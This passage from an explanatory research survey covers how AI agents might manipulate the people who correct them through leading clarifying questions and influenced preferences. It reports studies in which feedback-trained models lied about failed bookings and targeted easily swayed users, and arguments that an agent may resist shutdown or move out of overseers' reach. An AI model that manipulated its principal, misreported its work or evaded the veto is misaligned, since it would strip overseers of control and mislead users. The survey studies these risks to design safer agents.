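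Everitt and colleagues describe a related design that replaces the hypothetical with a real coin toss. It is meant for a system that answers factual questions and earns reward when its predictions come true. If such a system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and cause the bankruptcy. To prevent this, a coin toss decides whether people read each answer. If they read it, the system's reward is 0 whatever happens. If they don't, a machine later checks the answer and assigns the reward. The system therefore has a reason to influence events only when nobody sees its answer.

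The remedy has several drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the default, and the agent will follow that choice even if it is a bad one. The mother's answer was correct in the grid only because the researchers defined it as correct. If the father had been the wiser parent, the counterfactual agent would have asked the wrong person every time. The agent also has to estimate an answer that it may never hear. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, it can learn to do this only if people react the same way in actual and hypothetical cases, and the estimate can take a lot of computation.

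The same paper notes that the agent may also ignore a real instruction that people wouldn't have given under the default policy, which is a more serious drawback for anyone who wants to correct the agent. Suppose the principal sees the agent start to delete her photographs and tells it to stop. If it had followed the default and only asked its neutral question, she would have seen nothing alarming and wouldn't have told it to stop. An agent that cares only about the hypothetical answer could treat her objection as irrelevant, unless it took the objection as evidence of what that answer would have been.

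### What the protection leaves open

An uninfluenceable learning process stops the agent from choosing its goal, but the agent may still treat people badly in pursuit of it. For example, it may have an incentive to learn faster or more thoroughly than people would like. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates someone about her preferences. Such an agent has no incentive to ask leading questions, because it benefits from true answers.

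Koen Holtman, who wrote *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, makes a broader objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its goal is to maximise how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can alter that goal, so the process meets the definition, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman concludes that the definition needs further constraints to separate the teacher's state of mind from the parts of the world the agent is free to change.

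Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can influence the people who modify it. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" would need exact definitions of asking and of a parent, or the agent could satisfy the wording without doing what the designers meant.

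Fixing the process in advance conflicts with one of the main reasons for wanting a corrigible agent, which is that people can repair mistakes they didn't foresee. If the designers get a definition wrong, the agent has no more reason to accept a correction than Carey's agent with the sign error had. But if they leave the process open to correction, the agent can gain by influencing the people who correct it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for an "almost unriggable" compromise that is easier to specify and to change at run time, but leave open whether one exists.

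## Whether questions change what people believe and want

A leading question usually misleads the agent without changing what the principal believes or wants. She says yes to "Shall I clear out all this old junk for you?", but she still needs her tax records. Some questions may also change what she believes about her files, or how much she cares about keeping them. Her answer is then sincere, and the agent won't discover a problem by asking again in neutral words.

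### The reply, the belief and the preference

The alarm salesman's question could affect his customer in three ways. She might say yes because it is awkward to say no, while still thinking that she doesn't need an alarm. She might take the question as a hint that there have been burglaries nearby, and so come to believe an alarm would be useful. Or she might start to care more about security, and give up a holiday to pay for an alarm, though her beliefs about burglary haven't changed.

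To find out which had happened, someone neutral could ask her again the next day. If she now says no, the salesman changed only her reply. If she says yes but changes her mind on seeing the true burglary figures, he changed a belief. If she knows the figures and still wants the alarm, he probably changed her preference or helped her notice one she already had, though it is hard to tell which.

An agent can allow for a distorted reply if it knows how its wording affects the principal, and it can correct a false belief by giving her the facts. A changed preference is harder to handle because her answer accurately reports what she now wants. It also violates the off-switch game's assumption that the plan's value to the principal is fixed before the agent acts.

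Suppose the agent with the old files asks its user, "Do you really want to be a person who hoards things?", and she stops minding if she loses them. Every deletion is now worth 10 points by her new standards. By her old standards, deleting everything is still worth only 2, and asking a neutral question would have been worth 8. If the agent measures her good by the standards she ends up with, it prefers the loaded question, which scores 10, to the neutral one, which scores 8. It would gain by making her easier to please even though it has no interest in disk space or in collecting approvals.

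### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how an agent can change what a person believes and wants. Standard models of decision-making score every action by one fixed reward function. In this model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the agent's actions can change. The model therefore covers changes in both beliefs and preferences, but doesn't separate the two.

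In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he goes back to how he was. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, and wants the system never to do it, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob rates each showing at +100, and wants the system to carry on even if he were to lose interest. If doing nothing counts as 0, three rounds come out like this:

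| Whose standards count | Conspiracy theories every time | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

In the middle row, the system loses 100 points on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third round on. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. Asking Bob doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because he would sincerely say "never" before the influence and "always" afterwards.

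Most people will side with the original Bob. But the same payoffs could also represent a man who dreads exercise, whose assistant nags him into running every morning until he is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. People presumably judge the two cases differently because of how the influence worked and how it affected the man's grasp of the truth, neither of which is included in the payoffs.

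Their example of a woman called Alice is closer to ordinary deference. Alice has health problems, so she tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her a burger. An agent that is supposed to defer to Alice now has two conflicting decisions from her. The problem is worse if the agent was trained to maximise her later satisfaction. It may then have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is more satisfied that way than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well, and she really is content by the time she orders the burger.

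### Eight ways of choosing whose standards count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an agent should aim for when the person can change:

| What the agent tries to satisfy | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | Rewards turning them into someone easier to please |
| The person as they end up | Gives the agent even more freedom to change them |
| The person as they were at the start | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
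| The people they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | May leave the agent almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the agent less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers judge correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
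| Every version of the person, each of whom must prefer the result to no agent at all | Often permits only doing nothing |

All eight either reward unwanted influence in some cases or are too cautious to be very useful. In Bob's case, the eighth permits only inaction, because his two selves disagree about everything else.

An agent that serves a person's original preferences may still change them, even though this looks like the safest choice because the agent gains nothing by replacing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and no longer wants to be one, but the agent keeps him at it because it is still serving his original wish.

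To deal with rigged answers, Armstrong and colleagues proposed that the agent pursue whatever the principal would have said under a default policy. This closely resembles the fourth row, and it would stop the agent from converting Bob. But if the default is to leave her alone, the agent also has to disregard a better view that she reached because the agent explained something well.

Designers could instead limit how far ahead the agent plans, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. It would work in Bob's case, because a system that looked only two rounds ahead would gain nothing by converting him. The loss on the first showing would cancel the gain on the second. But clickbait raises a person's engagement immediately and erodes their trust later, so a short-sighted system favours it even though a far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues also consider an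 agent that can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and that scores each moment by the person's preferences at the time. They prove that if this agent plans far enough ahead, it will make the switch whenever the new preferences would give a higher average score in the long run.

These small examples use numbers chosen to make the conflict clear. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled whose standards count. How much the problem matters for clarifying questions depends on whether, and how much, questions change people.

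### Smashed cars and a robber's tattoo

In the best-known experiment on question wording, from 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was just over 40 miles an hour when the question used the phrase "smashed into each other" and just under 32 when it used "contacted each other".

The verb may have changed only the students' replies, if those who weren't sure of the speed took it as a hint about what number to give. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed", 16 said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who hadn't been asked about speed. Nobody had mentioned glass earlier, so a few students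 had apparently come to believe something new about the accident, though most of those who heard "smashed" still answered correctly.

Chatbots can have a similar effect. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of asking mock witnesses misleading questions. A written survey produced false memories in 21.6% of cases, a chatbot with a fixed script in 26.8%, and a chatbot that composed its own replies in 36.4%. The last rate was nearly three times the control group's and was about the same a week later. This chatbot may have produced more false memories than the survey because it could respond to a mistaken answer by confirming it. When people said they were unsure, it still made misleading suggestions, for instance about whether a robber had a tattoo.

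Researchers had set that chatbot up to mislead, and it asked about a past event rather than what anyone wanted. But a principal's memory also matters when an agent asks clarifying questions. Asking "Which of these did you finish with last year?" may leave her believing that she finished with all of them.

### When there is no preference to ask about

Sometimes a question can't reveal a preference because the principal hasn't formed one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. She can't say what depth she wants until somebody explains it. The paper sorts features into three kinds: those a person can state a preference about when asked, such as price; those she can judge only after seeing examples; and those that need a technical explanation.

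In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

These figures include any preference that a participant wrote down. They don't show whether she would have kept it, or whether other examples would have led her to a different one. Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as built during the conversation, but each of their simulated shoppers has a target item in mind from the start, and the agent's explanations only make her aware of what she already wants. The agent can teach a shopper too little, but it can't persuade her to want something else.

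The models often taught the shopper too little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right item 94.3% of the time when it had her full preferences in advance. When it had to talk to her for up to five turns and then let her choose from its recommendations, the pair succeeded 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in this conversational setting in any of the three product areas.

If an agent could only ask neutral questions and never explain anything, many principals would be unable to answer. But an agent that explains gains influence over the answer. Suppose it asks a principal whether she wants her files in "cold storage", and she doesn't know the term. She will probably say yes if it tells her only that cold storage is cheap, and no if it tells her only that she would have to wait hours to open a file. Both statements can be true, and she needs to hear both, but the agent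 decides whether she does.

### After an honest question, less checking

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether AI agents ask leading clarifying questions, or how such questions change what people say they want. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions, each offering two options with their advantages and drawbacks.

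Every participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock herself, then respect her choice but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within a week.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
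| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better, though they didn't report trusting it more. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in one that no question had (43%). The smart-lock user had just told the assistant how she wanted the lock installed, so she may have assumed it was handling that part correctly.

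The questions may not explain the whole difference. When the assistant asked nothing, the program chose between the two options at random, so its recommendations suited people less well and gave them more to object to. Zheng and colleagues chose to study questions and tailored answers together because that is how users meet them. Separating their effects would require a group that got tailored recommendations without answering any questions.

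The result matters for control because an agent often asks a question before it seeks approval for a plan. If answering the question makes the principal less likely to check the plan, her veto becomes less reliable, even when the question was neutral and she answered it correctly. An agent that wanted her to approve a plan carelessly could ask her a harmless question just beforehand.

### How persuasive a model can be

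An agent's incentive to manipulate its principal, its ability to do so, and whether it actually does are three separate matters. It has an incentive when a different answer from her would raise its score, and it has the ability when it could change her answer if it tried. The simulated child that sought out the convenient parent had an incentive and acted on it, but it could not persuade anybody. Today's chatbots have shown considerable ability to persuade people, mostly in studies where researchers told them to.

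*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled people with a strong incentive to win. Members of the public exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three experiments, these participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

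The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

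A clarifying question of one or two sentences has little room for claims, so it is probably less persuasive than a 14-minute debate. But given the finding about accuracy, a principal can't be relied on to notice when an agent's explanation has given her a false belief, and she may then answer the agent's question based on that belief.

Much of the effect also wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36–42% of the shift produced by conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because some of the AI's effect lasted, people can't only have been telling the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But a policy opinion combines beliefs about what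 the policy would do with preferences about what should happen, and these experiments don't show which of these changed.

A brief effect can still matter if the principal acts before it fades. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the original donations had already been made. Similarly, if a principal approves a deletion and has second thoughts the following week, the deletion has already happened.

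### Persuading people who don't know it

In all those experiments, the conversation was about the issue in dispute. An agent that slanted its questions would instead be trying to influence someone who had come to it for another purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a similar situation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

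Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people to sit through a debate. Karthik Tadepalli had argued much the same a week earlier in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He accepts that models are more persuasive than human experts in studies, but finds no evidence that they are persuading people on that scale in the real world.

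People seem to resist persuasion better when they know about it, so covertness alone doesn't make influence weak. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who were told beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and saw its exact instructions, were persuaded less on all 60 policy issues tested. The covert chatbot probably had so little effect because it had to wait for the subject to come up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

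A clarifying question doesn't have that limitation, because the agent asks it at the moment of decision and about the thing being decided. The principal may also have no settled view on how her files should be arranged, whereas many people have held their political opinions for years. For both reasons, the 1-point result may understate the effect a slanted question could have. It is better evidence against a slow drift in her deeper values, at least over eight weeks.

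### Learning to steer from a thumbs-up

None of these models had to discover persuasion on its own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce manipulation that nobody had asked for. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it towards the conversations users liked, and repeated the process several times.

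In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure. After training, it did one of three things instead:

- it said that the booking had gone through;
- it cast doubt on the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?";
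- it carried on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking the user for more information.

The weather question and the request for more details can both look like clarifying questions. The weather question steers the user towards dropping a request that the model can't fulfil. The request for more details is pointless as a way of learning what the user wants, but it delays the bad news. Someone who saw the conversation but not the error might mistake either one for diligence.

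The researchers then had another model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. The trained model stopped lying about the booking and steered users away from it instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour when the model acted as a therapist, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

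In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward a model for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and gave the rest appropriate advice. An evaluator who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. An agent that asks questions could similarly learn to ask most principals neutral questions and save leading ones for people who are easily swayed.

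When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They draw no firm conclusion about intent, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Training could evidently produce an agent that manipulates people but never says so.

The experiment links a training incentive to actual behaviour, but under conditions designed to produce that behaviour. The users were language models, and the researchers chose feedback rules that rewarded bad conduct. They found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which are also small and now old. These results don't show how often a current agent would do the same with real people.

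Later work has mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for people's well-being, attributes sycophancy to preference labels that reward affirmation, and notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether the tendency comes from human feedback or is already present after a model's initial training on text. It also cites a comparison of 11 models which, in 48% of moral conflicts, backed whichever side the user had taken. If a sycophantic agent guesses which answer its principal is leaning towards and words its question to suit, her reply will mostly repeat that guess, even though the agent has no outcome of its own to push.

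### Models that ask and models that steer

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions and not steering the user. It used 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. In the test of clarifying questions, every request lacked a crucial piece of information, and a model lost 4 points out of 10 if it asked about something other than the most important gap.

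In the test for value manipulation, a simulated user stated an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and then described a choice where following it would mean giving up a conventional benefit, such as money. A model scored well if it helped the user follow the value and badly if it steered the user towards the conventional benefit.

On average, models scored 24.2% for asking clarifying questions and 42.1% for avoiding manipulation. Twelve older models scored below 10% for asking, while four of the newest (GPT-5, its "thinking" version, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62% and 81%. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant.

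A developer can score well on asking clarifying questions but poorly on avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic had one of the four newest models that asked most and the best results across all six behaviours, but came last for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Meta came first, at 56.2%. xAI did well on both, with Grok 4 among the frequent askers and a developer average of 52.0% for avoiding manipulation. So the two behaviours don't seem to be opposed, but training a model to ask more probably won't determine how it treats the answers.

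The manipulation score may penalize open persuasion, which some users would want. For example, a model may lose points for telling the user she would be better off taking the money, even though it has hidden nothing and she can reject the advice. A model that accepts every odd preference will score well, whether it respects the user or just agrees with everybody. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with the average of 468 human raters, though individual raters agreed with one another even less.

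Sturgeon and colleagues published scores for models that are now more than a year old, and each test consists of a single request and response. They also tested the two behaviours separately, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model slants its clarifying questions. A direct test could give an agent a reason to prefer one answer, let it word its own question, and compare people's answers with those they give when someone else asks neutrally.

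## Designs that protect the answer or do not depend on uncertainty

Designers can try to protect the principal's answer so that it reflects her interests rather than the agent's. They can also try to make the agent accept her decision even when it is no longer uncertain what she wants. A safe agent probably needs both, because protecting the answer is useless if the agent then ignores it, and obedience is of little use if the agent has manipulated her answer.

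### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt study an agent that can influence a person before she decides whether to stop it, and that then decides whether to comply. They combine three conditions:

- obedience: the agent shuts down whenever she asks, even in situations where it never expected her to ask;
- vigilance: she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it;
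- caution: stopping the agent does her no harm on average, so that a stop is worth at least 0 to her.

The agent has to ensure all three, including her vigilance. She can be vigilant and still stop it more often than she needs to.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent's expected value to her is never negative. If she asks it to stop, it stops, and she gets the value of stopping. If she doesn't ask, her vigilance means that continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. So she does at least as well as if she had always stopped the agent, and caution means that always stopping it is worth at least 0 to her.

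Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it sorts its principal's files by first converting them all to a format only it can read. Halfway through the job, a vigilant principal would let it continue even if she regretted starting it, because stopping it would leave her unable to read any of her files.

The guarantee is weak because vigilance depends on what the principal knows. In the file example, 80% of batches are safe to delete. If she knows nothing else, approving a deletion is worth 2 points on average, so she has no need to stop the agent. An agent that knew which batches held her tax records could say nothing, delete everything and still meet all three conditions, although telling her would have raised the average to 8. Carey and Everitt say that an agent that meets the conditions can't avoid shutdown by deceiving her or withholding information.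 By their definition, this seems to hold only when she would otherwise have reason to refuse. If only half the batches were safe, a vigilant principal would refuse them all until the agent told her more.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the conditions allow other kinds of manipulation. The agent may influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

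An agent can also stop at the right moments without obeying anyone. In Carey and Everitt's main example, a chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what she really wants, and then do the opposite of what she tells it. This serves her as long as the chatbot is right about what she wants, but it fails her if she comes to care mainly about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is obedient and keeps her vigilant, she will be at least as well off as if it had been stopped, even if her values change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. No other kind of agent can guarantee this for every such change.

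An agent in an assistance game tries to stop at the right moments. Carey and Everitt prove that it will do so if:

1. it knows her values for certain by the time it decides;
2. it fully controls whether it shuts down;
3. she never asks for shutdown when she doesn't need it;
4. it knows everything she had observed when she made her decision.

These conditions are strict. Carey's agent with the sign error was wrong about its principal's values, and an overcautious principal stops harmless plans. In the partially observable off-switch game, the agent may not know what the principal has seen.

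Designers could instead write the three original conditions directly into the agent, as limits on how it may pursue its task. The main objection, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that the agent would need to know what is good for the human in order to tell whether she was vigilant and whether stopping was harmless. Designers who could supply that knowledge could tell the agent to do what is good for her, and her instructions would hardly matter. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as training the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. These may help, but the guarantee holds only if she is vigilant every time.

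The requirement to keep the human vigilant gives the agent a reason to inform her, at least when she would otherwise refuse. Some older designs compensate the agent for a shutdown so that it gains nothing by influencing her request, but Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent also has no incentive to make sure she gives the right instruction.

### Questions that show what the agent has learned

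A question can show a person something about what the agent believes. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. It asks by showing a person two movements and letting her choose.

| Aim of the question | Movements the robot shows | Result |
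|---|---|---|
| Learn as much as possible | One low, with the dishes stacked; one high, with the dishes not stacked | She wrongly thinks the robot doesn't know where to stack them |
| Reveal what it has learned | Both with the dishes stacked, at different heights | Her choice tells the robot nothing new about the height she prefers |
| Both | One low throughout; one high at first, then lowered; both with the dishes stacked | The robot learns about height, and she sees that it knows where to stack them |

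To find the third kind of question, the robot needs a model of how she interprets what it shows her. It summarises what it would currently do about each feature of the task and how unsure it is. It then estimates what she would infer about both from each possible question.

Habibian and colleagues tested the combined method in simulations, online surveys and in-person studies. The robot learned people's preferences as fast as with the best existing methods, and its questions also kept people informed about its progress. Questions chosen only to help the robot learn revealed no more about its progress than random questions did, and the robot learned no more about people's preferences from questions chosen only to reveal its progress than from random ones.

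The same idea could help the agent with the old files. Suppose it wrongly believes that its principal never needs old tax records, and is unsure only about her photographs. If it asks "Shall I keep your photographs?", she learns nothing about its plans for the tax records. But if it asks her to choose between deleting only the tax records and deleting both, she can see the mistake.

But she can correct it only if the agent accepts an answer other than the two options. A salesman who asks whether she would like her alarm in white or grey is also offering two options, and he chooses ones in which she buys the alarm because he wants to make the sale. The robots in these studies had no reason to prefer one answer, but an agent that did could use the same model of her to choose questions that made it look better informed than it was.

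### A reviewer who was not asked

Someone other than the principal could judge the exchange later. This reviewer is not tired, hurried or reluctant to say no, and can compare the question's wording with a neutral version.

The agent that scores 10 points for every yes averages 8 points with a neutral question and 9.5 with a leading one. If a reviewer spots a leading question with probability r and cancels both the approval and the points, the leading question is worth 9.5(1 − r) points on average, which is less than 8 once r is above about 16%. A subtler wording that got a yes 85% of the time would gain the agent less, so the reviewer would have to catch only about 6% of cases to make it worse for the agent than the neutral question, but those cases would be harder to spot. Screening similarly pushed the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment towards subtler manipulation.

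A reviewer also can't judge what the agent left out. "Shall I fetch the top item?" looks like a fair question to anyone who doesn't know that the bracket is giving way. Carey and Everitt mention that AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan. An adviser arguing against the plan might bring up the bracket, but only if it had access to the robot's sensor readings. An agent that loses points when a reviewer objects also has a reason to influence the reviewer.

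### Why a benevolent goal does not protect the veto

Designers who can't fully protect the principal's answers may not be able to rely on an agent's devotion to human welfare instead. Clark argues that such an agent might interfere with her veto when it is certain of its goal. He considers a "settled" agent, one that doesn't expect people to teach it anything about its goal or to catch its mistakes. If there is a 10% chance that people will overrule it, and it would lose 50 points when they did, their veto reduces its expected score by 5 points. Clark calls this possibility of an override the "veto variable". The agent could accept the loss or reduce it by making itself indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, or moving its operations out of their reach.

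An agent that aims to maximise human welfare counts any harm to its overseers as a loss, but that loss may be small relative to the total. Suppose 200 people in a town of 10,000 oversee an agent that is trying to maximise the town's total welfare. Manipulating the overseers can destroy at most all of their welfare, which is about 2% of the total. If the manipulation produces gains worth more than 2% of the total, it serves the agent's goal. For an agent serving all of humanity, Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people. The harm to them would then deter the agent only from manipulation that gained less than about 0.00025% of the total.

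This result holds only for some ideas of welfare. It assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight and that manipulation harms only the overseers. If everyone is worse off for living under a system that nobody can hold to account, the harm grows with the population and may well outweigh the gain. Manipulation may also be too difficult or risky to attempt, and Clark doesn't estimate how often it would be worthwhile.

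Clark tested whether current models could work out the incentive for themselves. He gave eight models from different developers a bare description of a settled agent whose overseers might intervene, and asked what followed. In 60 of 79 answers, the model concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models completed the whole argument in most of their answers. The argument is evidently easy to find, though Clark notes that the test is not evidence about any deployed model's goals.

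Clark suggests several remedies. More people could share the veto, or designers could make influence harder to exert and easier to detect. Even an agent that is certain of its goal could have a reason to keep the veto if it expected people to catch its mistakes. It would then also have a reason to inform them, since they can't catch mistakes they don't know about. But that expectation fades as the agent becomes more competent, much as the reason to defer fades when an agent has learned all it can about what people want. Clark also suggests treating respect for the overseers' autonomy as a rule that no gain can outweigh.

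### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi builds a rule of this kind into the agent's objective. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deference: +1 for proposing a plan and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off;
2. access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch will work;
3. truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise;
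4. low impact: a penalty for side effects that change what it would still be possible to achieve;
5. the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> have to be far enough apart that success on the task can never make up for a failure higher in the list. For deference, the condition is

α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + ½α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>

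where B is the most that the task can be worth in either direction. Suppose B is 30 and the weights on truthfulness, low impact and the task are 62, 61 and 1. The weight on deference must then be above 62 + 30.5 + 30 = 122.5. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 points on the deference score, or more than 245 after weighting. The most it could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task together is 124 + 61 + 60 = 245.

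Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for approval, whatever it believes about the task. It would ask before deleting the files even if it were 99% confident and its principal made mistakes 5% of the time, whereas an assistance-game agent would delete them without asking. It would also wait in the partially observable game, where an agent that only wants the best result sometimes acts without asking. The drawback is that it would also wait for approval from the toddler in the self-driving car.

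The design gives the agent a reason to seek approval but little reason to ask an open question or volunteer a fact. The agent gets full marks for truthfulness as long as it says nothing false, even if it stays silent. It can ask "Shall I fetch the top item?" without mentioning the bracket and still get full marks, because the question is not a false statement. Only the task score, which ranks last, could give it a reason to mention the bracket.

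Nayebi also shows that accepting correction doesn't by itself make an agent beneficial, since a principal may approve harmful plans. To guarantee no net harm, he borrows Carey and Everitt's conditions and assumes that stopping is harmless and that the principal is already vigilant. Carey and Everitt instead require the agent to keep the principal vigilant.

In practice, an agent would have to learn the scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the error. His result for a series of decisions is much weaker and offers little assurance about long tasks. It requires each safety margin to exceed twice everything the agent could gain or lose later, which is possible only if the agent weights each step less than a ninth as much as the one before. Even then, the bound over ten steps multiplies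 the error relative to the safety margins by more than 400 million.

Benavoli and colleagues explain why a fixed bonus for obeying an order to stop can fail. If obeying is worth 50 points and each remaining batch of files is worth 10, the agent will obey when four batches remain but not when six do. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that included it would have the same infinite value, so the agent couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one. They instead propose strict priority, in which the agent first compares plans by whether they comply with the order, and considers the task only to choose between plans that comply equally well.

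They recommend strict priority mainly for orders to stop, which are fairly clear. It is harder to apply to other rules. For example, an agent that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive a car, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Strict priority also doesn't give the agent a reason to ask about the task itself. On questions about the task, Benavoli and colleagues' agent defers to a fallible principal only if it is uncertain what she wants, even if it lets her answer "I can't choose between these".

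### Taking away the gain from resisting

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes an agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by resisting correction. It can be applied to almost any goal. In his example, an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile.

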